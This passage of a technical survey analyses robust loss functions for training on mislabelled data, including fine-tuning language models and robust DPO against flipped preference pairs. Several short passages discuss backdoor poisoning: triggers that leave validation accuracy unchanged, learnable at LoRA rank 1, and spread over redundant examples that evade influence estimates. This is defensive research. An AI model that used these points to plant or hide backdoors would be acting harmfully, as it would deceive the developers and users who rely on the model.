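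The "correct" probabilities are those of the distribution that produced the samples, including any labelling errors, so recovering the clean probabilities requires clean samples. An attacker who looks at the dataset before adding to it also violates the assumption that the samples are independent.

The theorem also has little bearing on memorisation. Its proof keeps the network architecture fixed and increases the amount of data until the training loss is close to the expected loss for every parameter value at once. A network that has memorised its data violates this condition, because its training loss is near zero and its loss on new data is not.

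Under a second theorem in the paper, any point the training algorithm converges to has zero gradient if the parameters stay bounded. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters may not stay bounded without weight decay or a similar restraint. The proof also assumes that every step lowers the full training loss, but Adam, the optimiser used, does not guarantee this on small batches. Even where the theorem holds, it does not rule out a memorised solution or a poor local minimum, because the gradient is zero at those points too.

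### A wrong label regains its weight

Classical influence calculations hold the model at its fitted value. During training, an example's weight changes as the model changes. When the model fits a bad example slightly better, the example's probability rises, which raises its weight and speeds up the fitting.

Consider a single wrong label whose score z rises during training while the other scores stay fixed. Under GCE,

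dz/dt = p^q (1 − p),

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Since dp/dz = p(1 − p), the time needed to go from probability p₀ to p₁ is

∫ dp / (p^(1+q) (1 − p)²), taken from p₀ to p₁.

The table gives the time needed to reach a probability of one half.

| Starting probability | Cross-entropy | q = 0.5 | q = 0.7 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 13 |
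| 0.01 | 5.6 | 21 | 39 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 64 | 184 | 1,013 |
| 0.000001 | 14.8 | 2,001 | 22,600 | 1,000,000 |

The time needed to fit an improbable label is roughly 1/(q p₀^q), where p₀ is the label's starting probability. With q = 0.7, a label that starts at 0.001 takes 23 times as long as under cross-entropy. Nearly all of this time passes while the probability is still tiny. The robust loss hardly slows fitting once the probability reaches 0.5, since going from there to 0.9 takes 12.2 units of time, compared with 10.2 under cross-entropy.

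A softmax never gives a label a probability of exactly zero, so every memorisation time in the table is finite. The loss delays memorisation, possibly for longer than anyone would train, but does not prevent it. Truncated GCE has no gradient when the label's probability is below a threshold, so an example below the threshold cannot be memorised through its own gradient, but training on similar examples can still raise the label's probability above it.

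The calculation ignores interactions between examples through shared parameters. If several copies of the bad example affect the same score, their effects add up, and the time shrinks in proportion to the number of copies. At a starting probability of 0.001 and q = 0.7, about 23 copies are enough to cancel the delay.

The same feedback occurs outside classification. *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (Li and Dong, 2026) applies robust divergences to diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. With the Hellinger distance, an example with a scaled denoising error of m has weight exp(−m/4), which is 0.007 at m = 20 but 0.78 at m = 1. Under every smooth divergence Li and Dong consider, the weight returns to 1 as the error goes to zero.

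### When a pretrained model is a good first fit

In the income example, starting from the median, a robust first fit, kept the bisquare from settling on the outlier. A classifier with one coefficient, θ, shows how much the final fit can depend on the starting point. For input x, the model gives label 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−θx)). Suppose that 80% of the examples have input 1 and the correct label 1, while 20% have input 10 and the wrong label 0.

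Cross-entropy has a single minimum, at θ = −0.13, where the model gives the clean examples' correct label a probability of 47% and so misclassifies all of them. GCE with q = 0.7, starting from θ = 0, where both labels are equally likely, settles at θ = −0.18. The correct label's probability there is 45%, so the model also misclassifies the clean examples. But if the starting model already gives their correct label a probability above about 57%, GCE training reduces the weight of the bad examples, and the correct label's probability rises towards 100%.

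The start matters here because one coefficient has to serve both groups of examples. It matters less for a network that can set its output at each input freely. Suppose there are two possible labels at some input, a share ε of the recorded labels is wrong, and p is the probability of the wrong label. Under GCE, p rises when

(p/(1 − p))^(q−1) > (1 − ε)/ε.

For q below 1, the wrong label's probability p rises when it is small and falls when it is large, so it settles at the same value from any starting point. A good starting point only delays this. The gamma loss always behaves this way, because its equivalent q, γ/(1+γ), is below 1. For q above 1, the outcome depends on the starting point. With q = 1.5 and 60% wrong labels, p rises towards 1 only if it starts above 31%.

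In fine-tuning, the pretrained model replaces the median as the first fit. Its advantage is that it was trained without the bad fine-tuning examples, whereas a classical first fit has to be computed from the contaminated data. Whether it is a good first fit depends on what it learned about the task in pretraining.

Robust losses are well suited to tasks the model can already mostly do, where the bad examples contradict what it has learned. A wrong step in a familiar kind of calculation starts with a low probability, so the loss gives it much less weight, while the correct steps around it keep theirs.

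Cross-entropy is better than the loss −p, which corresponds to q = 1, for teaching a model new facts and skills. With −p, a correct answer that starts at a probability of 0.01 needs 108 time units to reach one half, against 5.6 for cross-entropy. Li, Qiu and colleagues found that cross-entropy did better on letter puzzles and when they tuned models on languages with little training data.

The worst case is a model that already favours the wrong answer before fine-tuning. If it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 0.3, then at q = 0.7 an example labelled "Sydney" has a weight of 0.70 and one labelled "Canberra" has a weight of 0.43. Robust fine-tuning would therefore slow the correction of a misconception.

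Li, Qiu and colleagues also give a theoretical account of when −p outperforms cross-entropy, but it does not distinguish this case from the favourable one. They define a model as strong if the probabilities it assigns to the true token and to the token in the training data sum to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases. A model that is confident in a wrong training token can therefore qualify. Their theorem also compares only how fast the two losses reduce error at the first instant of training. They caution that predicted probability is an imperfect measure of capability when a model is confidently wrong.

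Adding a new output layer creates another problem. Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with a new classification layer to sort biomedical questions into three classes. Such a layer typically gives each class a probability near one third at first, so correct and wrong labels begin with about the same weight. Even with the original labels, GCE failed to produce a useful classifier, while the S-divergence loss reached 58.7% accuracy and cross-entropy 56.0%. Pretraining the body of the network is evidently not enough to make the whole classifier fit well at the start.

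### Stopping early and restricting the update

Early stopping relies on the fact that networks tend to learn common patterns before wrong labels. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Li, Xia and colleagues, accuracy on the correctly labelled training images rose quickly at first, while accuracy on the wrongly labelled ones rose slowly and then sped up several passes later. Stopping after the quick early rise but before this speed-up keeps most of the useful learning.

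A robust loss makes this interval longer. In the single-label calculation, suppose training stops at time 20. Under cross-entropy, a wrong label that started at a probability of 0.001 has reached 0.91 by then. With q = 0.7, it has reached only 0.0012, while a correct label that started at 0.1 has reached 0.89. Combining a robust loss with early stopping can therefore let the model learn this correct label without memorising the wrong one, which neither method would achieve alone. However, the model would also fail to learn any correct label that started at 0.001.

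It is harder to know when to stop training when the data contains a backdoor than when it contains ordinary label noise. With label noise, a developer can watch accuracy on a clean validation set and stop when it begins to fall. A backdoor doesn't lower that accuracy, so the developer can't see the harm and would have to choose the stopping time from the learning rate and the expected starting probabilities.

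Low-rank adaptation restricts how the weights can change instead of shortening training. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this leaves 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model.

A low rank plausibly limits the memorising of scattered label errors, because having fewer trainable numbers makes it harder to fit many unrelated mistakes. It is a weak restraint on a consistent pattern such as a trigger, which can be learned with a rank of only 1. With r = 1, the correction is b(a·x), which adds the fixed vector b to the layer's output in proportion to how strongly its input x contains the direction a. This is enough if a picks out the trigger and b pushes the output towards the attacker's response.

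### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

The influence functions in the robustness theorems describe an ideal estimator on an ideal distribution. Researchers who work with trained networks use a related quantity to ask which training examples caused a particular output. For a training example z and a test example z′, the estimate is

∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the loss and H now stands for its curvature matrix at the trained parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this formula to deep learning. It is meant to approximate what would happen to the loss on z′ if someone removed z and trained again. If that worked well, a developer could measure directly how far each fine-tuning example had shifted a model, under any loss.

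The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, which seldom happens with neural networks. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the curvature, which changes what the formula measures. Ghosh and Jana report that Samyadeep Basu and colleagues (2021) found such estimates hard to interpret in deep networks, and that Bae and colleagues (2022) found they often approximate the proximal Bregman response well. This response is the change in a trained network when one alters the weight of a single example but penalises changes in the other predictions and in the parameters. It differs from the effect of retraining, but it can still help to find mislabelled examples.

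Recent work on language models supports a similarly qualified view. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and trained one model on all the data and another without the examples containing it, so they knew which examples the model had learned the property from. They then checked whether three versions of the influence estimate gave those examples high scores. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the property, the model size and the method.

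Facts seem especially difficult to trace to training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite Akyürek and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned a model on facts that were new to it and found that an ordinary keyword search identified the relevant training examples better than a gradient-based method did.

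*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tests influence estimates by retraining a language model with 67 million parameters 270 times, each time with a different group of sentences removed. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for 15 grammatical phenomena, removing the most influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The scores therefore help to rank examples, but they caution that this test does not show that the scores predict the size of the effect. They also rescale every gradient to the same length before comparing them, which stops a few large gradients from dominating but discards information about gradient size.

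These experiments test estimates of influence, not whether a robust loss reduces it. They also point to a problem with using such estimates to look for poison. The estimates may miss redundant examples, whose effect disappears only if one removes the whole group. If 200 poisoned examples all teach the same response to the same trigger, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each could have a leave-one-out influence near zero even though together they produce the entire backdoor.

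## How well do these losses work on mislabelled data?

Researchers measure the effect of wrong labels by corrupting a known share of the labels in a training set, training a network on it and testing the network against correct labels. Most use uniform noise, for which exact guarantees exist, and train small image classifiers from scratch, while far fewer have tested fine-tuning.

### Guarantees under uniform noise

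In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) call a loss noise-tolerant if the classifier that minimises its average on noisy labels also minimises its average on clean ones. A loss tolerates uniform noise if it is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the network predicts. The earlier proof for mean absolute error relies on this property, which cross-entropy lacks. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that ordinary training with mean absolute error is enough to learn the true classifier despite the noise.

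*When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise* (Wei and Liu, 2020) covers two-label problems in which the error rates differ between the classes. Wei and Liu train a classifier to maximise the divergence between the joint distribution of predictions and labels and the distribution that would hold if the two were independent. If a share e₁ of one class and e₂ of the other have wrong labels, the noise multiplies this objective by 1 − e₁ − e₂ and adds a bias term. For the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, the bias term is always zero, so the best classifier stays the same and training doesn't require knowing the error rates. Other divergences, such as Jensen-Shannon, need further conditions for this to hold.

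The S-divergence losses are not symmetric at any setting that Jana and Ghosh allow, so they prove a weaker result. Let R(θ) be the average loss on clean labels, θ* the parameters that minimise it, and θ^η the parameters that minimise the average loss under noise rate η. For η below 1 − 1/J,

R(θ^η) − R(θ*) ≤ [η/(J − 1 − Jη)] × (1/A)[J − J^(1−β) + ((1+β)/B) |1 − J^(1−B)|],

with A and B as before. The factor that contains η is zero without noise and grows without limit as η approaches 1 − 1/J. The rest bounds how much the loss, added up over all labels, can vary with the prediction, so it measures the departure from symmetry.

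With ten classes, 40% noise, β = 0.1 and λ = −0.5, A and B are both 0.55. The noise factor is 0.08 and the remaining factor is 10.35, so the bound is 0.83. On the same scale, giving every class a probability of 10% produces a loss 2.24 higher than a perfect prediction. The noise can therefore add at most 37% as much loss as guessing would.

The next table repeats the calculation for other settings. The second-to-last column gives the probability of the correct label at the best fit when that label appears 60% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy that Jana and Ghosh measured on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 40% noise.

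| β, λ | Bound | Cost of guessing | Ratio | Best-fit probability | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −1 | 1.65 | 7.84 | 21% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| 0, −0.5 (GCE, q = 0.5) | 0.69 | 2.74 | 25% | 95% | 84.7% |
| 0.1, −0.5 | 0.83 | 2.24 | 37% | 87% | 78.9% |
| 0.5, −1 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 82% | 59% | 66.8% |
| 0.1, 0 (density power) | 6.27 | 2.06 | 305% | 60% | 58.8% |

Jana and Ghosh infer from the bound that a larger β tolerates more noise, but at λ = −1, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces accuracy by 29 points even though the bound falls. The bound falls only because the whole loss shrinks. The ratio accounts for this shrinkage and matches the accuracies much better.

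The best-fit probabilities suggest a reason for the pattern. The density power loss reproduces the label frequencies, errors included, so each wrong label has a probability of about 4% and, at β = 0.1, a weight of 0.73. With β = 0.1 and λ = −1, the loss sharpens the probabilities so strongly that each wrong label has a probability of about 0.03% and almost no weight. With β = 0.5 and λ = −1, the exponent on the observed label's probability is the same (B = 1), but the loss hardly sharpens the probabilities and does little better than the density power loss. So a redescending weight seems to help against uniform noise only if the loss also lets the network become more confident than the label frequencies justify.

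None of these experiments includes the gamma loss. It is GCE on rescaled scores, and a network can rescale its own scores, so it should reach about the same accuracy as GCE with the corresponding q. But the γ that corresponds to q = 0.7 is well above the values statisticians normally use.

### Tests with up to 50% wrong labels

Jana and Ghosh tested about forty losses and settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), each of which has ten classes. They trained small networks for 250 passes through the data, used six- or seven-fold cross-validation, and corrupted only the training folds. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the clean test folds.

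| Loss | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 40% noise | Fashion, clean | Fashion, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density power, β = 0.1 | 98.1 | 58.8 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 67.3 | 37.2 |
| GCE, q = 0.5 | 97.9 | 84.2 | 89.3 | 78.2 | 66.3 | 46.8 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 55.9 | 46.8 |
| S-divergence, β = 0.05, λ = −0.8 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 86.5 | 84.7 | 66.2 | 52.7 |
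| S-divergence, β = 0.1, λ = −1 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 64.5 | 51.0 |
| Mean absolute error | 97.7 | 96.6 | 79.4 | 74.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

The density power loss at β = 0.1 is nearly cross-entropy, and on Fashion-MNIST their accuracies are within about a point of each other at every noise level. The best losses improve accuracy over this density power setting by 38 points on MNIST at 40% noise and by about 15 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, they still lose a fifth of the accuracy they reach on clean data.

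Small differences in accuracy between the robust losses mean little. GCE and the S-divergence loss with β = 0 are the same loss apart from a constant factor, which has almost no effect under the Adam optimiser, so Jana and Ghosh in effect ran some experiments twice. At q = 0.5 the two sets of CIFAR-10 results agree to within a percentage point, but at q = 0.7 and 10% noise, one run reached 55.3% and the other 45.2%. The setting β = 0.05, λ = −1 scored 36.9% on CIFAR-10 with 10% noise and 53.9% with 40%. The extra noise is very unlikely to have helped, so training probably failed in some of the folds at 10% noise. Three folds at 10% accuracy and three at 64% would average 37%.

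Li, Xia and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and also tested other kinds of noise. They averaged three runs of 150 passes each. For uniform noise, they redrew a share of the labels at random. This sometimes returns the correct label, so 40% noise leaves 36% of the labels wrong. The last column of the table shows GCE with q rising to 1.5 during training.

| Noise | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.9 | GCE, rising q |
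|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 83.3 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| Uniform, 40% | 67.9 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Uniform, 80% | 25.8 | 61.9 | 66.2 |
| Depends on the image, 40% | 61.4 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
| Depends on the class, 20% | 86.0 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| Depends on the class, 40% | 75.0 | 58.8 | 72.2 |

Further tests used two collections with natural labelling errors. On Animal-10N, where about 8% of the labels are wrong, GCE with a rising q scored 82.6% against 80.6% for cross-entropy. On part of WebVision, where about 20% are wrong, it scored 69.9% against 64.0%. These gains are much smaller than those under heavy artificial noise.

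### Why 40% class-dependent noise reverses the result

GCE beats cross-entropy by 3 points at 20% class-dependent noise but trails it by 16 points at 40%. Li, Xia and colleagues created this noise by relabelling trucks as automobiles, birds as aeroplanes and deer as horses, and by swapping cats and dogs, each with 20% or 40% probability. The other five classes kept their labels.

The best fit cannot explain the reversal. At 40% noise, 60% of the truck pictures still have the label "truck". The best fit under GCE with q = 0.9 gives each label a probability proportional to the tenth power of its frequency, so a network that recognises trucks would assign "truck" a probability of 98%.

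But the network first has to learn to tell trucks from automobiles. Early in training it can hardly do so, and in the combined group 70% of the labels are "automobile" and 30% "truck". Under cross-entropy, the network therefore gives the two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%. Each "truck" label still produces a gradient of size 0.7 on the truck logit, which pushes the network to find features that distinguish trucks. Under GCE with q = 0.9, the same network gives "truck" a probability of 0.02%, so these labels have a weight of about 0.0005. GCE thus treats the correct truck labels as outliers, and almost nothing pushes the network to separate the classes.

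At 20% noise the split is 60 to 40, and the weight of the "truck" labels is about 0.026, fifty times larger. Under uniform noise, trucks and automobiles lose the same number of labels, so neither has a majority in the combined group.

A network that calls every truck an automobile, every bird an aeroplane, every deer a horse and every dog a cat can get at most 60% of the pictures right. GCE scored 58.8%, and Taylor cross-entropy, another compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, scored 58.1%. The results varied by only a few tenths of a point between runs. Scores this close to 60% fit the explanation well, though only accuracies for each class could confirm it.

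A smaller q should do less damage. Li, Xia and colleagues used q = 0.7 on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, where GCE scored 41.2% and cross-entropy scored 43.7%. Early-learning regularisation, which keeps a network's predictions close to a running average of its earlier ones, reached 68.1% on the same task with its own training setup, so the labels contained enough information to do far better than either loss did.

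### Underfitting and collapse

Mean absolute error has the best guarantee of these losses but performs worst. Even with clean labels, it reaches only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as a network that gives one answer for every picture.

The symmetry behind the guarantee helps to explain the failure. Suppose a network's output does not yet depend on the picture. With ten equally common classes, the average of 1 − p is then 0.9 whatever the output is, so the loss does not correct a drift towards one class. Once the output has drifted far enough, pictures of the other nine classes have almost no weight. With cross-entropy, or GCE with q below 1, such a drift raises the average loss.

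Unequal class sizes make collapse more likely. In DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion pictures, one class makes up 66.9% of the data. Majumdar and colleagues trained a small transformer on it with clean labels. Cross-entropy reached 73.2% accuracy, while mean absolute error, GCE and truncated GCE all ended at 66.9%, having learned to predict the largest class every time. Before the network can recognise a class with 10% of the pictures, GCE with q = 0.7 gives that class a probability of about 0.2% and its examples a weight of about 1%. If a fine-tuning set contains a small group of important examples that are unusual but correct, they would be at the same risk.

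Discarding the least probable examples can fail in the same way. Jana and Ghosh tested a trimmed cross-entropy that ignores a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest loss. With 20% trimming, it scored 87.7% on Fashion-MNIST with 10% wrong labels but only 30.9% on clean data, where every example it discarded was correctly labelled.

Some losses avoid the problem by keeping part of cross-entropy. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) contrasts GCE, which replaces cross-entropy, with symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a multiple of 1 − p to it. Despite its name, symmetric cross-entropy is not symmetric in the sense used above. If cross-entropy is multiplied by a and 1 − p by c, an example's weight is a + cp. This never falls below a, so the loss is not redescending. On CIFAR-10, Li, Xia and colleagues used a = 0.1 and, with the usual constant, c = 40. A well-fitted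 label then has 401 times the weight of a very improbable one, and accuracy at 40% uniform noise was 85.4%. On CIFAR-100 they used a = 6 and c = 4, which reduces the ratio to 1.7, and the loss did no better than cross-entropy.

Both kinds of failure can be detected during training. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a network that has learned only the correct ones should match about 60% of the training labels. Much higher agreement means that the network has memorised errors, as it did with cross-entropy in the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier. If agreement is much lower, the network has learned too little, as happened with mean absolute error in the same experiment. Counting how often the network predicts each class reveals a collapse immediately and requires no correct labels.

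### Fine-tuned language models

Majumdar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two text tasks. On Emotion, which has six classes, it scored 58.5% with the S-divergence loss and 57.3% with cross-entropy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 2.7 points higher with the S-divergence loss. The paper describes flipping labels only in the image data, so these results appear to compare the losses on the original labels rather than measure robustness to label noise.

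The differences are also too small to be strong evidence. All the reported PubMedQA scores are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a validation set of 150 questions, so the gap would be four questions. The Emotion scores are consistent with a validation set of 2,000 examples, where the gap would be 25 examples, about one standard error of a single score.

The Emotion accuracies are surprisingly low, because a fully fine-tuned BERT normally scores above 90% on this dataset. Training only the new output layer, or using only a small part of the data, could explain this, but Majumdar and colleagues give no explanation. Whatever the cause, the experiment is weak evidence about models that have been fine-tuned successfully.

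Robust losses may help less in fine-tuning. In the low-rank adaptation tests in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026), cross-entropy reached 91.5% accuracy on news topics and 88.0% on film reviews with 30% uniform label noise, each in a single run. A pretrained model already separates such classes well, so most correct labels agree with one another while the errors are scattered.

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) does find a gain from robust losses. It tests weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and corrupts some of those labels further. The Hellinger loss, which for a single recorded label is GCE with q = 0.5, performed best at all the ordinary noise levels, sometimes beating the next best loss by 3%. Without added noise, the robust losses and cross-entropy performed about equally well, and at 50% noise every loss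 performed close to or below random guessing.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing these losses on mislabelled instruction data. They had a language model write 48,000 step-by-step solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems. 22,222 solutions reached the right answer and 25,778 reached a wrong one. They then fine-tuned models from several families on either the right or the wrong solutions, using cross-entropy or the loss −p, which is equivalent to GCE with q = 1.

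On mathematics benchmarks, models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right ones, and the choice of loss made little difference. On a mix of general, scientific and coding questions, cross-entropy training raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 27.4% to 37.3% with right solutions and to 38.9% with wrong ones. With −p, the scores were 37.8% and 36.8% respectively. A loss that filters out errors should narrow the gap between training on right and wrong solutions. That gap was already small with cross-entropy, so these results are a weak test of whether −p filters out errors.

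One reason is that a solution with a wrong answer still consists mostly of sound steps. Every example was bad by the usual definition, but only a small share of the tokens may have been. When Yu and colleagues had only 512 right solutions for a smaller model, adding five times as many wrong ones raised its average mathematics score from 20.4% to 26.4%. However, these were a model's own errors rather than planted ones, and they varied from one solution to the next. Thousands of examples that repeat the same false statement could have a very different effect.

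In the same experiments, −p beat cross-entropy when models were trained on short solutions, which averaged 426 tokens. It did much worse when they were trained on long ones, which averaged 9,062 tokens and contained many changes of direction, marked by words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Yu and colleagues argue that the model needs to learn these changes of direction, but −p gives them little weight because their tokens are improbable. Two of the models trained on long solutions with −p averaged more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 under cross-entropy, perhaps because they had not learned when to stop. Yu and colleagues used the same training settings for both losses, so separate tuning might have reduced the difference.

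### Choosing the parameter

Published advice on setting β and λ conflicts. Jana and Ghosh recommend β up to 0.1 and λ between −1 and −0.5. Majumdar and colleagues found that β up to 0.2 and λ of −0.4 or higher worked best. When Majumdar and colleagues set λ to −0.8, which is within the range Jana and Ghosh recommend, their DermaMNIST classifier predicted a single class at four of the five values of β and did barely better at the fifth.

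Much of the conflict comes from the data. Jana and Ghosh used balanced classes, up to 50% uniform noise and 250 training passes. Majumdar and colleagues tuned on clean labels, with one dominant class and 30 passes. The exponent B, which plays the role of q, makes the two ranges easier to compare. At β = 0.1, Jana and Ghosh's range runs from B = 0.55 to B = 1, while λ = −0.4 gives B = 0.46, so the values that were safe on DermaMNIST lie just below the mildest ones Jana and Ghosh recommend. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the mild end of their range gained much less. At 40% noise, β = 0.1 and λ = −0.5 gave 42.8% accuracy, about 10 points below the best settings. The stronger end is not always safe on balanced data either, since it includes β = 0.05 and λ = −1, which apparently failed in several folds at 10% noise.

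Roy and colleagues (2026) derive the optimal value of one exponent from the required breakdown point, but their rule does not fit this case. It leaves two other exponents unset and assumes that the data determine the model's parameters uniquely, which is not true of a large network.

In practice people try several values and compare them on held-out data. If nobody has checked the labels, the held-out data contain errors too. Li, Xia and colleagues tuned their losses on a tenth of the noisy training set. Under uniform noise this is sound in principle, because a classifier with true accuracy a matches a share

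(1 − η)a + η(1 − a)/(J − 1)

of the noisy labels, which rises with a as long as η is below 1 − 1/J. With ten classes and 40% noise, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 5.6, so the comparison needs about three times as many examples for the same precision.

Failures are harder to detect under class-dependent noise. The network that merges four CIFAR-10 classes into others has a true accuracy of at most 60%, compared with 100% for a perfect classifier. On validation labels with the same 40% noise, the merged network scores 72% and the perfect classifier 80%, so a true difference of 40 points appears as 8. If most labels for some group of inputs are wrong in the same way, validation on noisy labels favours the parameter value that reproduces the error.

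Changing the loss during training can make accuracy less sensitive to the choice of q. On CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent label noise, moving a fixed q between 0.85 and 0.95 changed accuracy by 8 points. When Li, Xia and colleagues let q rise during training and added a term that rewards confident predictions, a similar change in the starting value shifted accuracy by about 1 point. *NLKI* (2025), a study of small models that answer questions about pictures, trained with cross-entropy for two passes over the data before switching to a robust loss. An estimated 10 to 30% of the labels in its datasets were wrong. Starting with cross-entropy gives a new output layer time to reach a reasonable fit before the example weights depend on it.

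A small sample with verified labels is still useful. With 200 randomly chosen examples, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most 3.5 points. That is too imprecise to choose between q = 0.6 and q = 0.7, but easily precise enough to detect a network that has lost four of its ten classes.

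## Can they correct for flipped human preferences?

Developers often fine-tune a language model on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better, and training then makes the preferred response more likely. An annotator who slips or misreads the instructions can flip the pair by marking the worse response as better. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites estimates that 20–40% of the pairs in preference datasets are noisy. In one experiment in *TUR-DPO* (2026), randomly flipping 30% of the pairs lowered the standard method's win rate on school mathematics problems from 58.7% to 42.1%.

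That method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### DPO is a classifier with two labels

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y on prompt x, and let π₀ be the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. For a pair with recorded winner w and recorded loser l, the margin is

g = β log [π(w | x)/π₀(w | x)] − β log [π(l | x)/π₀(l | x)],

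where β is the DPO temperature. The margin is positive if training has made the winner more likely relative to the loser. DPO minimises −log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). This is cross-entropy with two labels, and p = σ(g) is the model's probability for the recorded preference. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of g and turns p into 1 − p.

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to g has magnitude 1 − p. This magnitude is close to 1 for a pair that contradicts everything the model has learned, so DPO's gradient has the same upper bound as cross-entropy's and doesn't fall back toward zero for such pairs.

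In ordinary fine-tuning, a robust loss can use what the model already knows to give a wrong label a low weight from the first step. DPO can't do this because training starts with π equal to π₀, so g is 0 and p is 0.5 for every pair, correct or flipped. A robust version of DPO has to learn from the preference data which pairs are unusual, so it depends on most of the labels being correct.

### The extra factor

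Fujisawa and colleagues (Masahiro Fujisawa, who is not the Fujisawa of the gamma-divergence) replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence behind DPO with a member of the Hölder family. In every member, the data enter only through the average of σ(g)^γ. Differentiating gives

∇σ(g)^γ = γ σ(g)^γ (1 − σ(g)) ∇g = −γ σ(g)^γ ∇(−log σ(g)).

A flipped pair's influence on the parameters is therefore its DPO gradient multiplied by σ(g)^γ and by a matrix that does not depend on the pair. As the pair's margin g goes to minus infinity, the DPO gradient stays away from zero but σ(g)^γ goes to zero. The influence then goes to zero too, as long as the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded. Fujisawa and colleagues call the method Hölder-DPO.

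They apply the same limit to DPO and four variants, and conclude that none of the five redescends.

| Method | Change to DPO | Pull of an extremely improbable pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 1 |
| cDPO | softens the labels, assuming that a share c is flipped | 1 − c |
| rDPO | corrects the loss for a known flip rate c | (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) |
| IPO | uses a squared distance from a target margin | unbounded |
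| Dr. DPO | reweights pairs by their likelihood | a non-zero constant |

The last row looks wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, define the Dr. DPO loss as −β′ log of the average of σ(g)^(1/β′) over the whole dataset. Its derivative multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by

σ(g)^(1/β′) / average of σ(g)^(1/β′).

The numerator goes to zero for a sufficiently improbable pair, but the denominator does not, because most of the dataset is clean. The proof by Fujisawa and colleagues computes the denominator's average over the flipped pairs alone, which forces their weights to average 1. With the average over all pairs, Dr. DPO redescends. Its loss is the first term of the gamma cross-entropy with γ = 1/β′, and it is minimised by the same parameters as generalised cross-entropy (GCE) with q = 1/β′. Hölder-DPO may still work better, but not because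 it redescends, since Dr. DPO does too.

### What the training loss does

The version that Fujisawa and colleagues train uses the density power divergence. Each pair contributes

−(1+γ) p^γ + γ p^(1+γ).

The second term of the true divergence is a sum over all possible outcomes. Fujisawa and colleagues treat σ(g) as a density over prompts and responses together, which makes the sum intractable, so they replace it with an average over the training pairs. They list this coarse approximation among the method's limitations. If we treat DPO as a classifier, the exact sum has only two terms, p^(1+γ) and (1 − p)^(1+γ), and omitting (1 − p)^(1+γ) changes the loss considerably.

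Differentiating the loss as trained gives a pull of γ(1+γ) p^γ (1 − p)² on the margin.

| Margin g | Probability p | DPO | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.000 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

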